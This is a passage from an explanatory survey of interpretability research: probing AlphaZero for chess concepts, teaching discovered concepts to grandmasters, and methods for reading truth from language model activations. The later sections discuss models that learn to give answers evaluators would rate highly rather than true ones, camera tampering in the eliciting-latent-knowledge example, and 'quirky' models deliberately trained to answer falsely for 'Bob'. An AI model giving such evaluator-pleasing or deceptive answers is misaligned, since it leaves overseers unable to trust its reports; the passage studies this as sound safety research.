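where each term is the performance of that version of the agent. If the broken agent earns 20 points, the original earned 100 and the repaired one earns 60, the score is 40/80 = 0.5. They subtract the score that the language model reaches without any explanation method, and they expect that some methods will make it do worse, by drawing attention to a real symptom that isn't the cause. The original agent takes the place of the unknown optimal policy in this formula, so a perfect score means only that the repaired agent performs as well as the original did, whatever mistakes the original was already making.

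## Concepts inside a chess program stronger than any human (from 2021)

Chess players have spent centuries developing a vocabulary for what makes a position good or bad. DeepMind's AlphaZero, which learned by playing against itself and never saw a human game, plays far better than the people who use that vocabulary. In most positions nobody knows the best move for certain, so people can't reliably mark AlphaZero's moves right or wrong, but they can still label which of their own concepts are present on the board.

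AlphaZero's neural network takes a position and outputs a probability for each move and an estimate of the game's result. Before the program moves, a procedure called Monte Carlo tree search uses the network to explore many possible continuations. Training adjusts the network to predict which moves the search will favour and who will win.

### Labels from an older chess program

In *Acquisition of chess knowledge in AlphaZero*, McGrath, Kapishnikov and colleagues (2022) investigated whether the network represents ideas that human players use. They defined a concept as any function that takes a position and returns a number. For example, a function could return 1 if the player to move has both a light-squared and a dark-squared bishop, and 0 otherwise. They took many of these functions from Stockfish 8, a conventional chess program whose developers had written formulas for king safety, threats,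 mobility (how freely the pieces can move) and many other features. They also wrote 116 more themselves.

A computer could then label every position in 100,000 recorded human games, with nobody looking at a board. For each concept, the researchers trained probes, the small classifiers described earlier, on up to 100,000 positions and tested them on 30,000 others. If z is the list of activations at one layer, a probe for a numerical concept finds the weights w and constant b that minimise

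average of (w·z + b − c)² + λ‖w‖₁

where ‖w‖₁ is the sum of the weights' sizes, ignoring sign. This second term pushes most of the weights to zero. It matters because each layer has 16,384 activations, and a probe that could use all of them freely might learn the concept itself instead of reading it from the network.

They repeated this for all 20 layers of the network's main part and for versions saved at different points in a million training steps. The scores show roughly where in the network and when in training a concept becomes readable. Layer 0, which is the raw input, and step 0, which is a network with random weights, serve as controls. As a third control, they trained probes on random labels, and these probes scored zero everywhere.

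For many concepts, the scores stayed low until about 32,000 training steps and then rose quickly. Within the network, scores usually increased over the first ten layers or so and then levelled off. From 64,000 steps onwards, a probe at the tenth layer accounted for more than 75% of the variation in Stockfish's overall score for a position. Probes at later layers were also better at detecting whether the opponent was threatening checkmate on the next move. The network therefore seems to calculate at least one move ahead before any search begins.

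McGrath and colleagues also tried to predict AlphaZero's estimate of a game's result from human concepts alone. When they used only the difference in the number of each type of piece, the weights approached the values beginners learn, such as about nine pawns for a queen. Material (the value of the pieces on the board) mattered early in training, while king safety and mobility became important later.

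Vladimir Kramnik, a former world champion and one of the paper's authors, reached similar conclusions by studying games between versions from different stages of training, before he had seen the other results. He thought the version from step 16,000 had only a crude understanding of material. It lost all 100 games to the version from step 32,000. He thought the main improvement between steps 32,000 and 64,000 was in king safety. His assessment supports the probe results because it comes from the games rather than the activations, although he described what he saw in human terms.

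### What these probes could not find

The 2021 preprint of *Acquisition of Chess Knowledge in AlphaZero* discusses the limits of this approach. A probe may detect something that merely accompanies the concept and, as with other probes, success doesn't show that AlphaZero uses the concept. Testing a concept's influence by changing it is difficult in chess because one change usually causes others. If a queen is shielding its king from attack, moving the queen out of danger also puts the king in check.

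The labels are also open to dispute. McGrath and colleagues call their choice of Stockfish 8 as ground truth arbitrary, since other programs, other versions of Stockfish and individual grandmasters would evaluate positions differently. A low score for "threats" could mean either that the network doesn't compute threats or that it evaluates them differently from Stockfish.

The researchers could explain one disagreement between a probe and Stockfish. They looked at the positions where the probe's prediction of Stockfish's overall score was furthest off. In 12 of these the prediction was too favourable to White, and in all 12 White could take Black's queen, often halfway through an exchange. Stockfish searches further during exchanges, so its scoring formula doesn't need to account for how they end. AlphaZero's search may stop in the middle of an exchange, so its network has to account for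 the rest of it. The probe's errors therefore probably reflected a real difference between the two programs.

A more basic limit is that someone must write a function for each concept before probing for it, so probing cannot reveal a concept missing from the researchers' list. McGrath and colleagues took the levelling-off after the early layers as a sign that their concepts covered only part of the network. They also split the activations into factors without using labels, but most of the factors in later layers remained unexplained.

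Human concepts also become harder to read in the later layers of another strong chess network. In *Exploring Human-AI Conceptual Alignment through the Prism of Chess*, Lomasov, Goldfeder and colleagues (2025) studied a network of grandmaster strength with 270 million weights. Probes could detect ideas such as control of the centre with up to 85% accuracy in the early layers, but only 50% to 65% in the deeper ones. They describe the deeper representations as alien, which may be right, but those layers could also contain familiar concepts in a form the probes can't read, or could have discarded whatever the network no longer needs to choose a move.

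### Comparing chosen and rejected lines

In *Bridging the human–AI knowledge gap through concept discovery and transfer in AlphaZero*, Schut, Tomašev and colleagues (2025) looked for concepts that AlphaZero has and people lack. They could not label examples of concepts nobody knew, so they used comparisons that AlphaZero's search already makes. For each position, the search finds a line of play it rates best and many others it rates lower or explores less. If a concept is the reason for the choice, it should be more strongly present along the chosen line than along the rejected ones.

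They started with positions where two versions of AlphaZero disagreed about the best move. The versions were 75 Elo rating points apart, which means the stronger one should score about 61% against the weaker one. Choosing these positions favours ideas that AlphaZero learned late in training.

For each position, they took the chosen line and several rejected lines, some of which branched off at the first move and others a move or more later. They ignored pairs that the search rated almost equally, because the choice between them might be arbitrary. They then recorded the network's activations at one layer for every position along each line, and looked for the vector v that solves

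minimise ‖v‖₁ subject to v·z⁺ₜ ≥ v·z⁻ₜ,ⱼ for every t and j

Here z⁺ₜ is the list of activations after t moves of the chosen line, and z⁻ₜ,ⱼ is the corresponding list for the rejected line that branches off at move j. If the plan is to avoid something, such as losing a piece, the inequality reverses. Minimising ‖v‖₁ favours vectors that use few activations.

Suppose a layer has only two activations. After one move they are (2, 1) on the chosen line and (1, 1) on the rejected line, and after two moves they are (3, 0) and (1, 2). The vector v = (1, 0) separates the lines using only the first activation, because its dot products are 2 against 1 after one move and 3 against 1 after two. The vector (0, 0) also satisfies the inequalities as written, because its dot products are all 0, so in practice one also has to exclude it, for example by requiring a minimum gap.

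Finding such a vector is weak evidence of a concept. One position provides few inequalities relative to the 16,384 entries of v at the layer of most interest, so some vector will nearly always fit. Schut and colleagues expected many of their candidates to represent known concepts or to apply to only one position. The method worked well when they tested it on concepts with human labels, but they could not use labels to choose among unknown concepts, so they used two filters instead.

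### Teaching a weaker network

The teachability filter is based on the idea that a real concept should help someone solve new problems. For each vector, Schut and colleagues collected "prototypes", their term for other positions whose chosen and rejected lines satisfied the same inequalities. They split the prototypes at random into a training set and a test set, and used an earlier version of AlphaZero as a student.

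The student had to have learned chess but not the concept, so the researchers chose the latest saved version of AlphaZero that picked the same move as the final version in fewer than 20% of the test positions. They trained this student to match the final version's move probabilities on the training prototypes, then measured how often the two picked the same move on the test prototypes. For comparison, they trained the same student on random positions from AlphaZero's games.

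Students learned faster from prototypes than from random positions. In some cases, 50 passes through a small set of prototypes brought a student to a level that AlphaZero had taken 10,000 to 250,000 ordinary training steps to reach. However, students trained on prototypes also improved more on random positions than students trained on random positions did, so some of the benefit may have come from prototypes being good training material in general, and not from the particular concept.

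This stage removed 97.6% of the candidates. Schut and colleagues attribute this to the requirement that the student agree with AlphaZero on fewer than 20% of positions, so the figure is weak evidence of how often teaching failed once they had a suitable student.

### New compared with human games

A concept can be teachable and already familiar to every strong player. To filter out such concepts, Schut and colleagues ran positions from grandmasters' games and from AlphaZero's games through the AlphaZero network. For each set, they calculated a list of basic directions from which the activations can be built up. They then measured how closely a candidate v can be reconstructed from k directions of each kind:

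novelty = min ‖v − Σ βᵢ uᵢ(human)‖² − min ‖v − Σ γᵢ uᵢ(AlphaZero)‖²

The sums run over k directions u, and each minimum is over the coefficients β or γ. If the error is 0.5 with the human directions and 0.3 with AlphaZero's, the novelty is 0.2. The researchers kept a concept only if its novelty was positive for every k they tried. This removed 27.1% of the remaining candidates, so out of 1,000 original vectors, about 24 would pass the teachability stage and 17 or 18 of those would also pass the novelty filter.

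They had already used the same two sets of games to decide where in the network to look. For 17,184 positions from each set, they calculated the rank of the activations, which is the number of independent directions needed to describe them. At layer 19, the rank was 7,857 for human games and 8,269 for AlphaZero's, out of a possible 16,384. At the layer that produces the move probabilities, the ranks were 6,544 and 6,771. They took this as evidence that AlphaZero's games contain concepts that human games don't.

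The evidence seems suggestive at best. The difference of 412 at layer 19 is only about 5%. Rank counts every independent variation, however small or useless, so the difference doesn't mean that AlphaZero has 412 extra concepts. It also doesn't show that AlphaZero's directions include all the human ones. Schut and colleagues considered whether AlphaZero's games contain more varied positions, and rejected this because the rank of the raw input was slightly lower for AlphaZero's games, at 728 against 730. But unusual arrangements of ordinary pieces could produce unusual activations without raising the rank of the input.

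Both calculations also compare games, not what people know. All the activations come from AlphaZero's network, and an idea that grandmasters understand but rarely get to play could look new. Schut and colleagues chose a numerical measure because judging novelty from a description is subjective and any description will resemble existing ideas. A test with people was still needed to find out whether the surviving concepts were new to them and whether they could learn them.

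### Four grandmasters

Schut and colleagues recruited four grandmasters who held or had held world championship titles. Each received puzzles based on three or four concepts, with different concepts for each player. In the first phase, the players solved four puzzles per concept. In the second, they saw the same puzzles with AlphaZero's preferred continuations, and in the third, they solved new puzzles for the same concepts. Each player saw between 36 and 48 puzzles, counting the repeats, and never received a name or description of any concept. An answer counted as correct if it matched AlphaZero's move.

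| Grandmaster | Correct before | Correct after | Change in percentage points |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 of 12 | 5 of 12 | +42 |
| 2 | 4 of 12 | 7 of 12 | +25 |
| 3 | 3 of 12 | 5 of 12 | +17 |
| 4 | 6 of 16 | 7 of 15 | +9 |

Together, the players went from 13 correct answers out of 52 to 24 out of 51. The published table gives the fourth player's improvement as 6%, which doesn't match the counts. Scores rose for 8 of the 13 concepts, stayed the same for 3 and fell for 2.

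The average gain was 0.85 puzzles per concept. Schut and colleagues report a standard error of 0.12 (a measure of how much an average might vary by chance), which appears to be a mistake. With whole-number changes in those proportions, the standard error can't be lower than about 0.32. The gain would still be fairly unlikely to arise by chance if the true standard error is close to 0.32, but the evidence is much weaker than the published figure suggests. Schut and colleagues describe the study as a proof of concept and say that statistical conclusions would need a larger one.

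The players' comments were mostly favourable. They called the ideas "clever" and "something new", and one called a plan "not natural". In one puzzle, a grandmaster moved a bishop to e3, a sensible developing move. AlphaZero first moved it to g5 and retreated to e3 only after Black attacked it with a pawn. The pawn's advance weakens the position of Black's king, which justifies the seemingly wasted move. In one continuation, White then gives up the queen for a knight and a bishop and gets the better position, but would be losing if the pawn had not moved.

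A second puzzle for the same concept involves a quiet queen move that prepares a pawn sacrifice in front of White's own king. Schut and colleagues concede that what the two puzzles share may not be immediately clear. They describe the concept as using tactical threats for long-term aims, but warn that this may not capture it fully. To interpret it further, they went back to concepts that people had already labelled, calculated how the vector relates to them, and found a link with "space", the amount of the board a player controls.

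The grandmaster who studied this concept went from 0 correct out of 4 to 2 out of 4. The player may have learned the concept, or may have learned to expect quiet, surprising moves from AlphaZero. Schut and colleagues mention the second possibility, but think that players at this level look for unusual ideas anyway and are less easily influenced. A control group could have tested this. The student network experiment included a control that trained on random positions, but no grandmaster studied AlphaZero's continuations from random positions.

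### AlphaZero as the answer key

This study uses AlphaZero's search and moves in place of human labels throughout. The search determines which lines count as good or bad examples of a concept. The student network learns to copy AlphaZero's moves, which are also the correct answers in the grandmasters' test.

This makes the method partly circular. Suppose AlphaZero consistently overrates some type of attack. A vector for that mistake could separate its chosen lines from its rejected ones, and a student could learn the mistake too. The vector might also look novel, because grandmasters don't play that way. A grandmaster who learned to predict the mistake would get a higher score.

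In a position with several equally good moves, a player could also lose a point for a perfectly good choice that wasn't AlphaZero's. McGrath and colleagues found that AlphaZero's preference between such moves can depend on chance events in training. In a common opening called the Ruy Lopez, many experts consider two of Black's replies equally good. After four separate training runs, AlphaZero's network gave them these probabilities:

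| Black's reply | Run 1 | Run 2 | Run 3 | Run 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Knight to f6 | 5.5% | 92.8% | 88.9% | 7.7% |
| Pawn to a6 | 89.2% | 2.0% | 4.6% | 85.8% |

If this position were used as a puzzle, the "correct" answer could change from one run to the next. These are the network's probabilities before any search, which might reduce the difference. Still, a strong preference for one move does not prove that the alternative is worse.

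The best reply to the charge of circularity is that game results, rather than AlphaZero's own evaluations, establish its strength. The rules of chess determine who wins, and AlphaZero reliably beat both top human players and the previous generation of chess programs. If its evaluations contained a serious and frequent error, it would tend to lose games. The choice of starting positions also helps, since the version that learned the ideas in question was 75 Elo points stronger than the version that disagreed with it.

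This reply is convincing about AlphaZero's play in general but less so about any particular puzzle, because a program can win a game despite some poor moves among dozens. A more direct test would be to play many games from each puzzle position, half starting with AlphaZero's move and half with the grandmaster's, with other strong programs playing both sides. If AlphaZero's move won more often, the answer key would have independent support.

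Even perfect moves would not show that the concept had been learned, or that AlphaZero uses it. A vector that separates two sets of lines may only correlate with the real reason for the choice. There was stronger evidence of use in CoinRun, where the agent ran into more buzzsaws after researchers removed the buzzsaw direction from its network. A similar edit could test whether AlphaZero stops finding the plans that a vector is supposed to explain.

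### Later work in chess and Go

*AI Finds A Way* (2026) cites a 2023 study by Shin and colleagues, which found that human Go players improved after superhuman programs arrived, partly by breaking away from traditional strategies. This suggests that people can learn from such programs without any analysis of the programs' activations. The finding makes it more plausible that the grandmasters learned something real from AlphaZero's moves, but it leaves open how much the concept vectors contributed, since the grandmasters saw only positions and moves.

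Several newer projects try to put a program's ideas into words. Cui, Ling and Ng (2026), in *Communicating Chess Strategies in Natural Language*, tested written strategies on people and language models, and found that descriptions based only on concepts have limits. They also caution against using language models instead of people to evaluate such descriptions.

In *Explaining Chess and Go with Discovered Motifs*, Press and Golubev (2026) write explanations as short computer programs that return true or false for any position, which makes them easier to test. To explain why one move is better than another, they use Stockfish 18 to continue the game after each. A good program should return true for positions where the better move has led to a lasting advantage and false for positions that follow the weaker move. It should also return false when a player starts with the better move but later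 loses the advantage. The rule "Black has a pawn on d6" separated the two moves in one case but failed this last test, because it was still true after the advantage had gone.

Each rule is tested on eight new positions of each of these three kinds, and its score is the lowest of the three accuracies. When Press and Golubev asked the language model Claude Fable 5 for explanations directly, the explanations scored 0.031. They then had the model build a collection of rules that are true more often in winning positions than in losing ones, and chose explanations from that collection. This raised the score to 0.296 in chess and from 0.159 to 0.314 in Go. An older method that selects concepts by probing a chess network scored 0.051.

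These scores are still low. A rule that answered at random for each position would average about 0.35, although the comparison is slightly unfair because a real rule tends to treat similar positions alike and can easily get a whole group wrong. Fifteen titled players preferred the new explanations in 59.9% of 232 choices, but the 95% confidence interval was 48.5% to 70.9%, so the preference could be due to chance.

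This test needs neither human labels nor access to a program's activations, and a rule has to work in positions the language model has not seen. But Stockfish still provides the correct answers, and Press and Golubev say they don't test whether an explanation matches the engine's internal reasoning. Many of the rules also concern familiar ideas, such as being ahead in material or having both bishops. The method is therefore good for finding known concepts that predict an advantage, but less suited to finding concepts unique to the machine.

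*Chessformer*, a 2026 paper on a new design for chess networks, splits a network's activations into 8,192 features without using labels. It reports that most of the features sampled were interpretable, judging by the positions that activated them most. As with image classifiers, though, a person has to recognise what those positions share, so a feature for an idea that no player has would probably look uninterpretable.

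### Outside games

Chess may be an easy case for learning a machine's concepts. *On the mechanical creation of mathematical concepts* (2025) argues that the existing vocabulary of chess is roughly enough for any single position, whereas a single mathematical problem can require a concept that doesn't exist yet. Its example is the idea of colouring in a problem about placing pieces. A well-known puzzle of this kind asks whether 31 dominoes can cover a chessboard with two opposite corners removed. Trying placements doesn't help much, but colouring shows that they can't, because each domino covers one black and one white square and the missing corners are the same colour. Schut and colleagues' examples fit this description of chess fairly well, since they mostly combine familiar ideas in unfamiliar ways.

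People or computers can verify a mathematical proof without trusting the machine that produced it, even if the idea behind it is new. Schut and colleagues chose chess partly because checking whether a concept is useful is easier there than at the frontiers of science or medicine. A chess program can establish its rating by playing thousands of quick games, but if a program recommends an unfamiliar cancer treatment, a trial can take years, and nobody sees how each patient would have done on the alternative. In the meantime, doctors who studied the program's recommendations might learn to predict them, and their scores on a test like the grandmasters' would rise whether or not their patients lived longer.

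## Reading truth from language models when people cannot check the answers (from 2021)

Mathematicians can write a proof in Lean, a formal language in which a computer checks every step. If a language model produces such a proof, people only have to confirm that the formal statement it proves matches the claim they had in mind. They don't have to follow the argument or trust the model.

The certificate proves whether the output is correct, but it contains no information about Claude's activations. To learn which concepts the model represents, or what led it to the argument, people still have to study the network.

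Wen, Ankner and colleagues (2025) point out in *Unsupervised Elicitation of Language Models* that most of what people want from language models has no reward that a computer can verify. If people instead train a model on their own judgements, it can learn their mistakes, or learn to write false answers that they will rate highly. Since 2021, researchers have therefore tried to read the truth from a model's activations, including for questions whose answers nobody can check.

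### The latent knowledge argument

Christiano, Cotra and Xu (2021) asked in *Eliciting latent knowledge* how to train an AI system to report what it knows, even when people cannot see it for themselves. Multicore's short introduction on the forum LessWrong, also titled *Eliciting Latent Knowledge*, gives the example of a model that predicts what a set of cameras will record. People use it to choose actions whose predicted recordings look good. Some actions tamper with the cameras, so the recordings look fine whatever is happening. The model must account for the tampering to predict those recordings, but the tampering isn't visible in them.

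Researchers disagree about whether language models know or believe anything. *Challenges with unsupervised LLM knowledge discovery* (Farquhar, Varma and colleagues, 2023) uses "knowledge" as shorthand for the information about the world that a model's weights encode. That definition is enough for the argument here.

An obvious approach is to train a truth probe on the model's activations for statements that people can label as true or false, then apply it to statements that people can't judge. The following questions show the difficulty.

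| Question | Correct answer | Answer people would give |
|---|---|---|
| Are cats mammals? | Yes | Yes |
| Is 22 + 59 = 237? | No | No |
| Does this ten-line program sort a list? | Yes | Yes |
| Is this 100,000-line program free of security flaws? | No | Yes |

On questions people answer correctly, a probe that reads the correct answer and a probe that reads what people would say give the same results. Both may be available in the activations, because representing what people believe helps a model predict human writing. The probes differ only on questions people would get wrong, which nobody can label correctly. Adding thousands of questions people answer correctly wouldn't help separate the probes, and adding questions with people's wrong answers as labels would favour the wrong probe.

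Friedl, Ward and colleagues (2026), in *The Impossibility of Eliciting Latent Knowledge*, proved a version of this argument for training a whole model. They call an answer truthful if it is true, and honest if it is the model's own best guess. A model may be neither truthful nor honest, and instead give the answer its evaluator would consider true. Christiano and colleagues called such a model a human simulator. Friedl and colleagues call it an evaluation simulator, since the evaluator need not be a person.

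They proved that if the evaluator makes mistakes during training that a model can learn to predict, every fully capable model will be an evaluation simulator. Even with perfect feedback during training, a training method that has no preference among fully capable models may still produce the simulator if the evaluator would make mistakes on some cases outside the training data. In their example, an engineer correctly labels every program in the training set but would miss subtle flaws in others. Predicting which programs are correct and predicting the engineer's labels work equally well on the training set, but they give different answers on the programs whose flaws the engineer would miss.

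The theorem shows that this can happen, not that it is likely. Real training methods favour some solutions over others, such as those that are easier to learn, and this might make honesty more or less likely. Friedl and colleagues also assume that the model and its developers describe the world with the same variables. Without this assumption, it may be unclear what an honest answer would be. Their result covers feedback that depends only on a model's behaviour, so it leaves open whether examining activations could help. However, a probe trained on human labels is subject to the same ambiguity. What it picks up depends on which feature is easier to read from the activations, and only experiments can determine that.

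### Alice, Bob and a model that gives false answers

Such an experiment needs a model that gives false answers while its activations contain the truth, and researchers who know the truth. Mallen, Brumley and colleagues (2023) built such models in *Eliciting Latent Knowledge from "Quirky" Language Models*. They trained each of eight language models separately on 12 sets of two-choice questions, which gave 96 models. They trained each model to answer correctly when the name "Alice" appeared in the prompt and to make one systematic mistake when "Bob" appeared.

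In the addition set, for example, Bob accepts a sum only if the first digit of the answer is one too high. The model learns to call 22 + 59 = 81 true for Alice and false for Bob, and 22 + 59 = 91 false for Alice and true for Bob. In another set, the question is whether one sentence implies or contradicts another, and Bob's answer depends only on whether the second sentence contains a word such as "not" or "never".

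Mallen and colleagues trained probes on Alice's prompts and tested them on Bob's. They scored each probe by AUROC, the probability that it ranks a randomly chosen true example above a randomly chosen false one. Guessing scores 0.5 and a perfect probe scores 1. They also calculated how much of the gap between untruthful and truthful behaviour each probe recovered. The calculation is the same as for Garg's share U, except that the floor is the score of a probe trained to predict Bob's answers and the ceiling is the score of a probe trained on correct answers in Alice's prompts. The best probe recovered 89% of the gap. Although the model was about to give Bob's wrong answer, its activations still contained the right one in much the same form as for Alice.

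In a harder test, they trained the probes on only the easiest quarter of Alice's questions and tested them on the hardest quarter of Bob's. Addition questions counted as harder when the smaller of the two numbers was larger. The best probe scored 0.79, which recovered 75% of the gap between the floor of 0.53 and the ceiling of 0.87 (calculated before rounding). This is easy-to-hard transfer, in which people label the cases they can judge and then use the trained probe on the cases they can't.

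Probes on the middle layers usually tracked the truth, but probes on later layers sometimes tracked what the model was about to output. Mallen and colleagues therefore chose the earliest layer where a probe did nearly as well as at the best layer, when tested on the same kind of questions it was trained on. This rule needs no labels for the hard questions or for Bob's prompts.

The experiment doesn't quite test the ambiguity in the table of questions. Alice's and Bob's answers differ on many of the training questions, so training would penalise a probe that read Bob's opinion. The labels don't settle whether the probe reads the truth or the model's upcoming output, since these agree whenever the prompt mentions Alice. The results are good evidence that a probe can separate the truth from the model's output, but weaker evidence about human mistakes that never show up in the training labels.

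The models also learned their errors in brief extra training that changed the weights only slightly, which may have left the original knowledge unusually easy to find. When Mallen and colleagues let this training change all the weights, the best probe's result fell from 76% to 69% on the models they compared.

They also tried to detect untrustworthy answers without working out the right ones. They recorded the probes' outputs at every layer for Alice's easy questions, then measured how unusual the pattern was for each new question. The best version distinguished Bob's hard questions from Alice's with an AUROC of 0.95. The detector could partly be responding to the name, but it worked less well on the three sets where the models had hardly learned Bob's mistakes, which suggests the behaviour mattered too.

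### Contrast-consistent search

All of these probes need some correct answers. Burns, Ye and colleagues (2022) tried to do without them in *Discovering Latent Knowledge in Language Models Without Supervision*. Their method, contrast-consistent search, relies on the fact that a statement and its negation can't both be true.

For each question, they write one version that ends in "Yes" and one that ends in "No", and record the model's activations for both. The most obvious difference between the two versions is the last word, so they subtract the average activations of all the "Yes" versions from each "Yes" version, and do the same for "No". Then they train a probe that turns the activations into a probability that the version is true. If p⁺ is the probability for "Yes" and p⁻ the probability for "No", training minimises the average over all questions of

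[p⁺ − (1 − p⁻)]² + [min(p⁺, p⁻)]²

The formula uses no correct answers. Its first term is zero when the two probabilities add up to 1. Alone, this term would let the probe answer 0.5 every time, so the second term rewards confidence by pushing the smaller probability towards zero. With probabilities of 0.9 and 0.2, the loss is 0.1² + 0.2² = 0.05. With 0.5 and 0.5, it is 0 + 0.5² = 0.25, and with 1 and 0, it is 0.

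Averaged over five models and ten sets of questions, the probe was right 71.2% of the time. Asking the models directly, with a correction for any tendency to favour one answer, gave 67.2%. A probe trained with correct answers reached 83.7%, so training without labels lowered accuracy considerably. Still, the activations clearly contained information that the outputs did not fully use.

Burns and colleagues also put absurdly wrong answers before each question, such as a claim that the 1992 Olympics took place on the moon. In the most affected model, the accuracy of direct answers fell from 80.4% to 70.9%, while the probe's rose slightly, from 82.1% to 83.8%. Correct answers in the same place had a similar effect, so the added text may have confused the model rather than encouraged it to give false answers. The result is therefore weaker evidence than it seems that the probe reads the model's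 knowledge rather than its output.

The loss also doesn't determine which end of the probe's scale means "true". A probe that gives 1 to every true version and 0 to every false one has a loss of zero, and so does a probe that does the opposite. Burns and colleagues scored each probe both ways and kept the higher accuracy, which requires correct answers. They proposed a method that doesn't require them, but didn't use it in their main tests. If the probe puts two statements at opposite ends, one must be false, so the statement that both are true must be false too. The false end is the one where the probe puts this combined statement. This only works if the model handles such combinations properly.

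A few labelled easy questions could settle the direction just as well. But truth and human belief agree on these questions, so we can't use them to tell which of the two the probe has found. Choosing the better direction can also make a useless method look good. Mallen and colleagues cite earlier work in which some probes with random weights scored highly after this step alone.

### Anything that flips

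Farquhar and colleagues proved that any yes-or-no property of the questions can have the consistency rewarded by the loss of Burns and colleagues, who had expected few features other than truth to have it. A probe can output 1 for the "Yes" version and 0 for the "No" version when a question has the property, and the reverse when it doesn't. One output is then always 1 and the other 0, so the loss is zero. The property need not relate to truth and could be whether the question has an even number of letters.

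The proof shows that such a probe exists in principle, but not that a simple probe would suffice or that training will find one. Farquhar and colleagues therefore tested what training finds. They asked Chinchilla, a language model with 70 billion weights, whether film reviews were positive or negative, and added the word "Banana" or "Shed" to each question at random. The probes' accuracy at judging the reviews fell to 50%, the same as guessing. In many runs, contrast-consistent search instead learned to tell "Banana" from "Shed" with 100% accuracy.

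In a more realistic version, the prompt said that a character called Alice thought the review was positive or negative, with her opinion again chosen at random. The probes learned Alice's opinion. "This answer agrees with Alice" is true of one version of each question and false of the other, so a probe that tracks agreement with Alice can achieve as low a loss as one that tracks the truth. Farquhar and colleagues concede that the probes may have learned something simpler, such as whether the same word appears twice.

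In a third test, the prompt explained that Alice always gives wrong answers about companies because she dislikes capitalism. Nearly half of the runs of contrast-consistent search gave Alice's wrong answers about companies, while most answers on other topics were right. The runs differed only in the random numbers they started from. Two simpler label-free methods did better.

One of these simpler methods ignores logical consistency. It subtracts the activations of one version from those of the other and finds the direction in which the differences vary most, known as the first principal component. In Burns and colleagues' tests, this method was 70.1% accurate, close to the 71.2% for contrast-consistent search. Farquhar and colleagues found that the two methods agreed on more questions than expected from their accuracies. The consistency loss therefore seems to contribute little. Both methods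 probably find the most prominent difference between the two versions, which in ordinary question sets is often that one is true and the other false.

Label-free methods are attractive mainly because people can train them directly on questions they can't answer. The next table gives the share of the gap that each probe recovered in Mallen and colleagues' models on Bob's hard questions.

| Probe | Trained on Alice's easy questions | Trained on all questions |
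|---|---|---|
| Best probe with correct answers | 75% | – |
| Contrast-consistent search | 54% | 15% |
| First principal component | 54% | 36% |

Both label-free probes got much worse when they had access to all the questions. These results still depended on Alice's correct answers to decide which end of each probe's scale meant "true". One likely reason the probes got worse is that mixing Alice's and Bob's prompts introduces other prominent differences, such as whether the model is about to give an answer.

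The label-free probes had the advantage that they rarely switched to tracking the model's output, and their performance on easy questions was a good guide to their performance on Bob's hard ones. But they were sensitive to wording. In Mistral 7B, one of the models, varying the phrasing of the questions reduced the score of contrast-consistent search from 67% to −1%, while the best probe trained on correct answers fell from 87% to 83%.

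*Cluster-norm for Unsupervised Probing of Knowledge* (2024) proposed a remedy that groups similar pairs of activations and subtracts each group's average, which removes distractions such as the difference between "Banana" and "Shed". This could help when a distraction splits the data into clear groups, but it gives no reason to expect that the most prominent remaining feature is the truth.

Label-free probes can be useful when the wanted feature is already prominent. In *Improving Preference Extraction In LLMs By Identifying Latent Knowledge Through Classifying Probes*, Maiya, Liu and colleagues (2025) had language models compare texts on qualities such as coherence, and read the models' preferences from the first principal component. In nearly every case, this matched human ratings better than asking the models directly, and probes trained on human ratings did better still. However, for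 text quality the human ratings were the correct answers, so these tests can't distinguish good writing from writing that people rate highly.

### Labels that predict one another

Wen and colleagues search for a set of labels instead of a direction in the activations. Their method, internal coherence maximisation, is based on the idea that labels expressing the same concept should be easy to predict from one another. For example, a language model given a hundred maths solutions marked correct or incorrect can often predict how the next one should be marked, but it couldn't if the marks were random.

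For a set of examples and proposed labels, the score is

U = α × (sum of the log probabilities of the labels) − (number of contradictions)

The model assigns a probability to each label after reading all the other examples with their labels. Simple rules define what counts as a contradiction. For example, two different answers to the same problem can't both be correct. These rules are meant to prevent trivial solutions, such as marking everything "true", which would make every label easy to predict.

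If the model gives the proposed label for each of three examples a probability of 0.9, the log probabilities add up to about −0.32. At 0.5 each, they add up to −2.08. With α = 50, the usual starting value, the scores are about −16 and −104 before subtracting contradictions. A single contradiction lowers the score by only a point or two, so the algorithm also repairs contradictions directly.

Trying every possible set of labels would take far too long, so the algorithm starts with about eight randomly labelled examples. It repeatedly picks an example, gives it the model's most probable label, repairs any contradictions, and keeps the change if the score rises. It sometimes keeps a change that lowers the score, but less often as the search goes on. It can also revisit earlier labels, so it usually recovers from a bad start. Finally, Wen and colleagues train the model on the resulting labels.

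| Task | Internal coherence maximisation | Trained on outside labels | Contrast-consistent search |
|---|---|---|---|
| Judging solutions to maths problems | 77.0% | 78.1% | 67.0% |
| Judging claims about common misconceptions | 90.9% | 92.0% | 63.0% |
| Choosing the more helpful and harmless answer | 68.0% | 65.5% | 53.0% |
| Predicting which blog post a man wrote | 79.7% | 80.5% | – |

The outside labels are correct answers in every task except the third, where each label is one person's opinion and the test uses a majority vote of four people. The fourth task is closest to the case where people can't judge the answers. Five people who tried it were right only about 60% of the time, but Wen and colleagues could still check the results because the bloggers had reported their own gender.

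They also trained an assistant based on Anthropic's language model Claude 4 Sonnet, using labels from this method instead of human judgements of its answers. On average, it scored about as well as an assistant trained with high-quality human labels, but did better on chat and safety and worse on maths and coding. The scores came from another Anthropic model, so they measure whether the answers met that model's standard.

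These results are much better than those of earlier label-free methods, but the method still depends on which concepts are natural to the model. Wen and colleagues showed this with pairs of poems in which the "better" poem was always the one that mentioned the sun. The method did no better than guessing, because mentioning the sun isn't part of the usual idea of a good poem. This failure is harmless, since no method could guess a private preference without being told. It is more worrying that the labels could be coherent but express the wrong concept, such as what most people believe or the views of a political party. The high score on misconceptions suggests that the labels followed the truth rather than popular belief on those questions, but people already know the answers to them.

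### When truth is not the most prominent feature

Canavan, Shrivastava and colleagues (2026), in *Three Concrete Challenges and Two Hopes for the Safety of Unsupervised Elicitation*, argue that the usual test sets make these methods look better than they are. In those sets, truth is often the most prominent feature, true and false examples are equally common, and every question has an answer. They built sets without these advantages and tested both label-free methods and easy-to-hard transfer on them. They used a simpler method that needs less compute in place of internal coherence maximisation. In this method, the model labels examples and then uses those labels to label more, over several rounds.

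In the first test, Llama 3.1 8B had to pick the correct solution to a maths problem from two options. When the prompt included a note that a character agreed with one of them, chosen at random, the accuracy of most methods fell by more than 10 percentage points. Extra punctuation in one solution usually changed accuracy by less than 5 points, and an unusual tense by less than 2. Canavan and colleagues think agreement reduced accuracy the most because it is the most prominent of the three features to the model.

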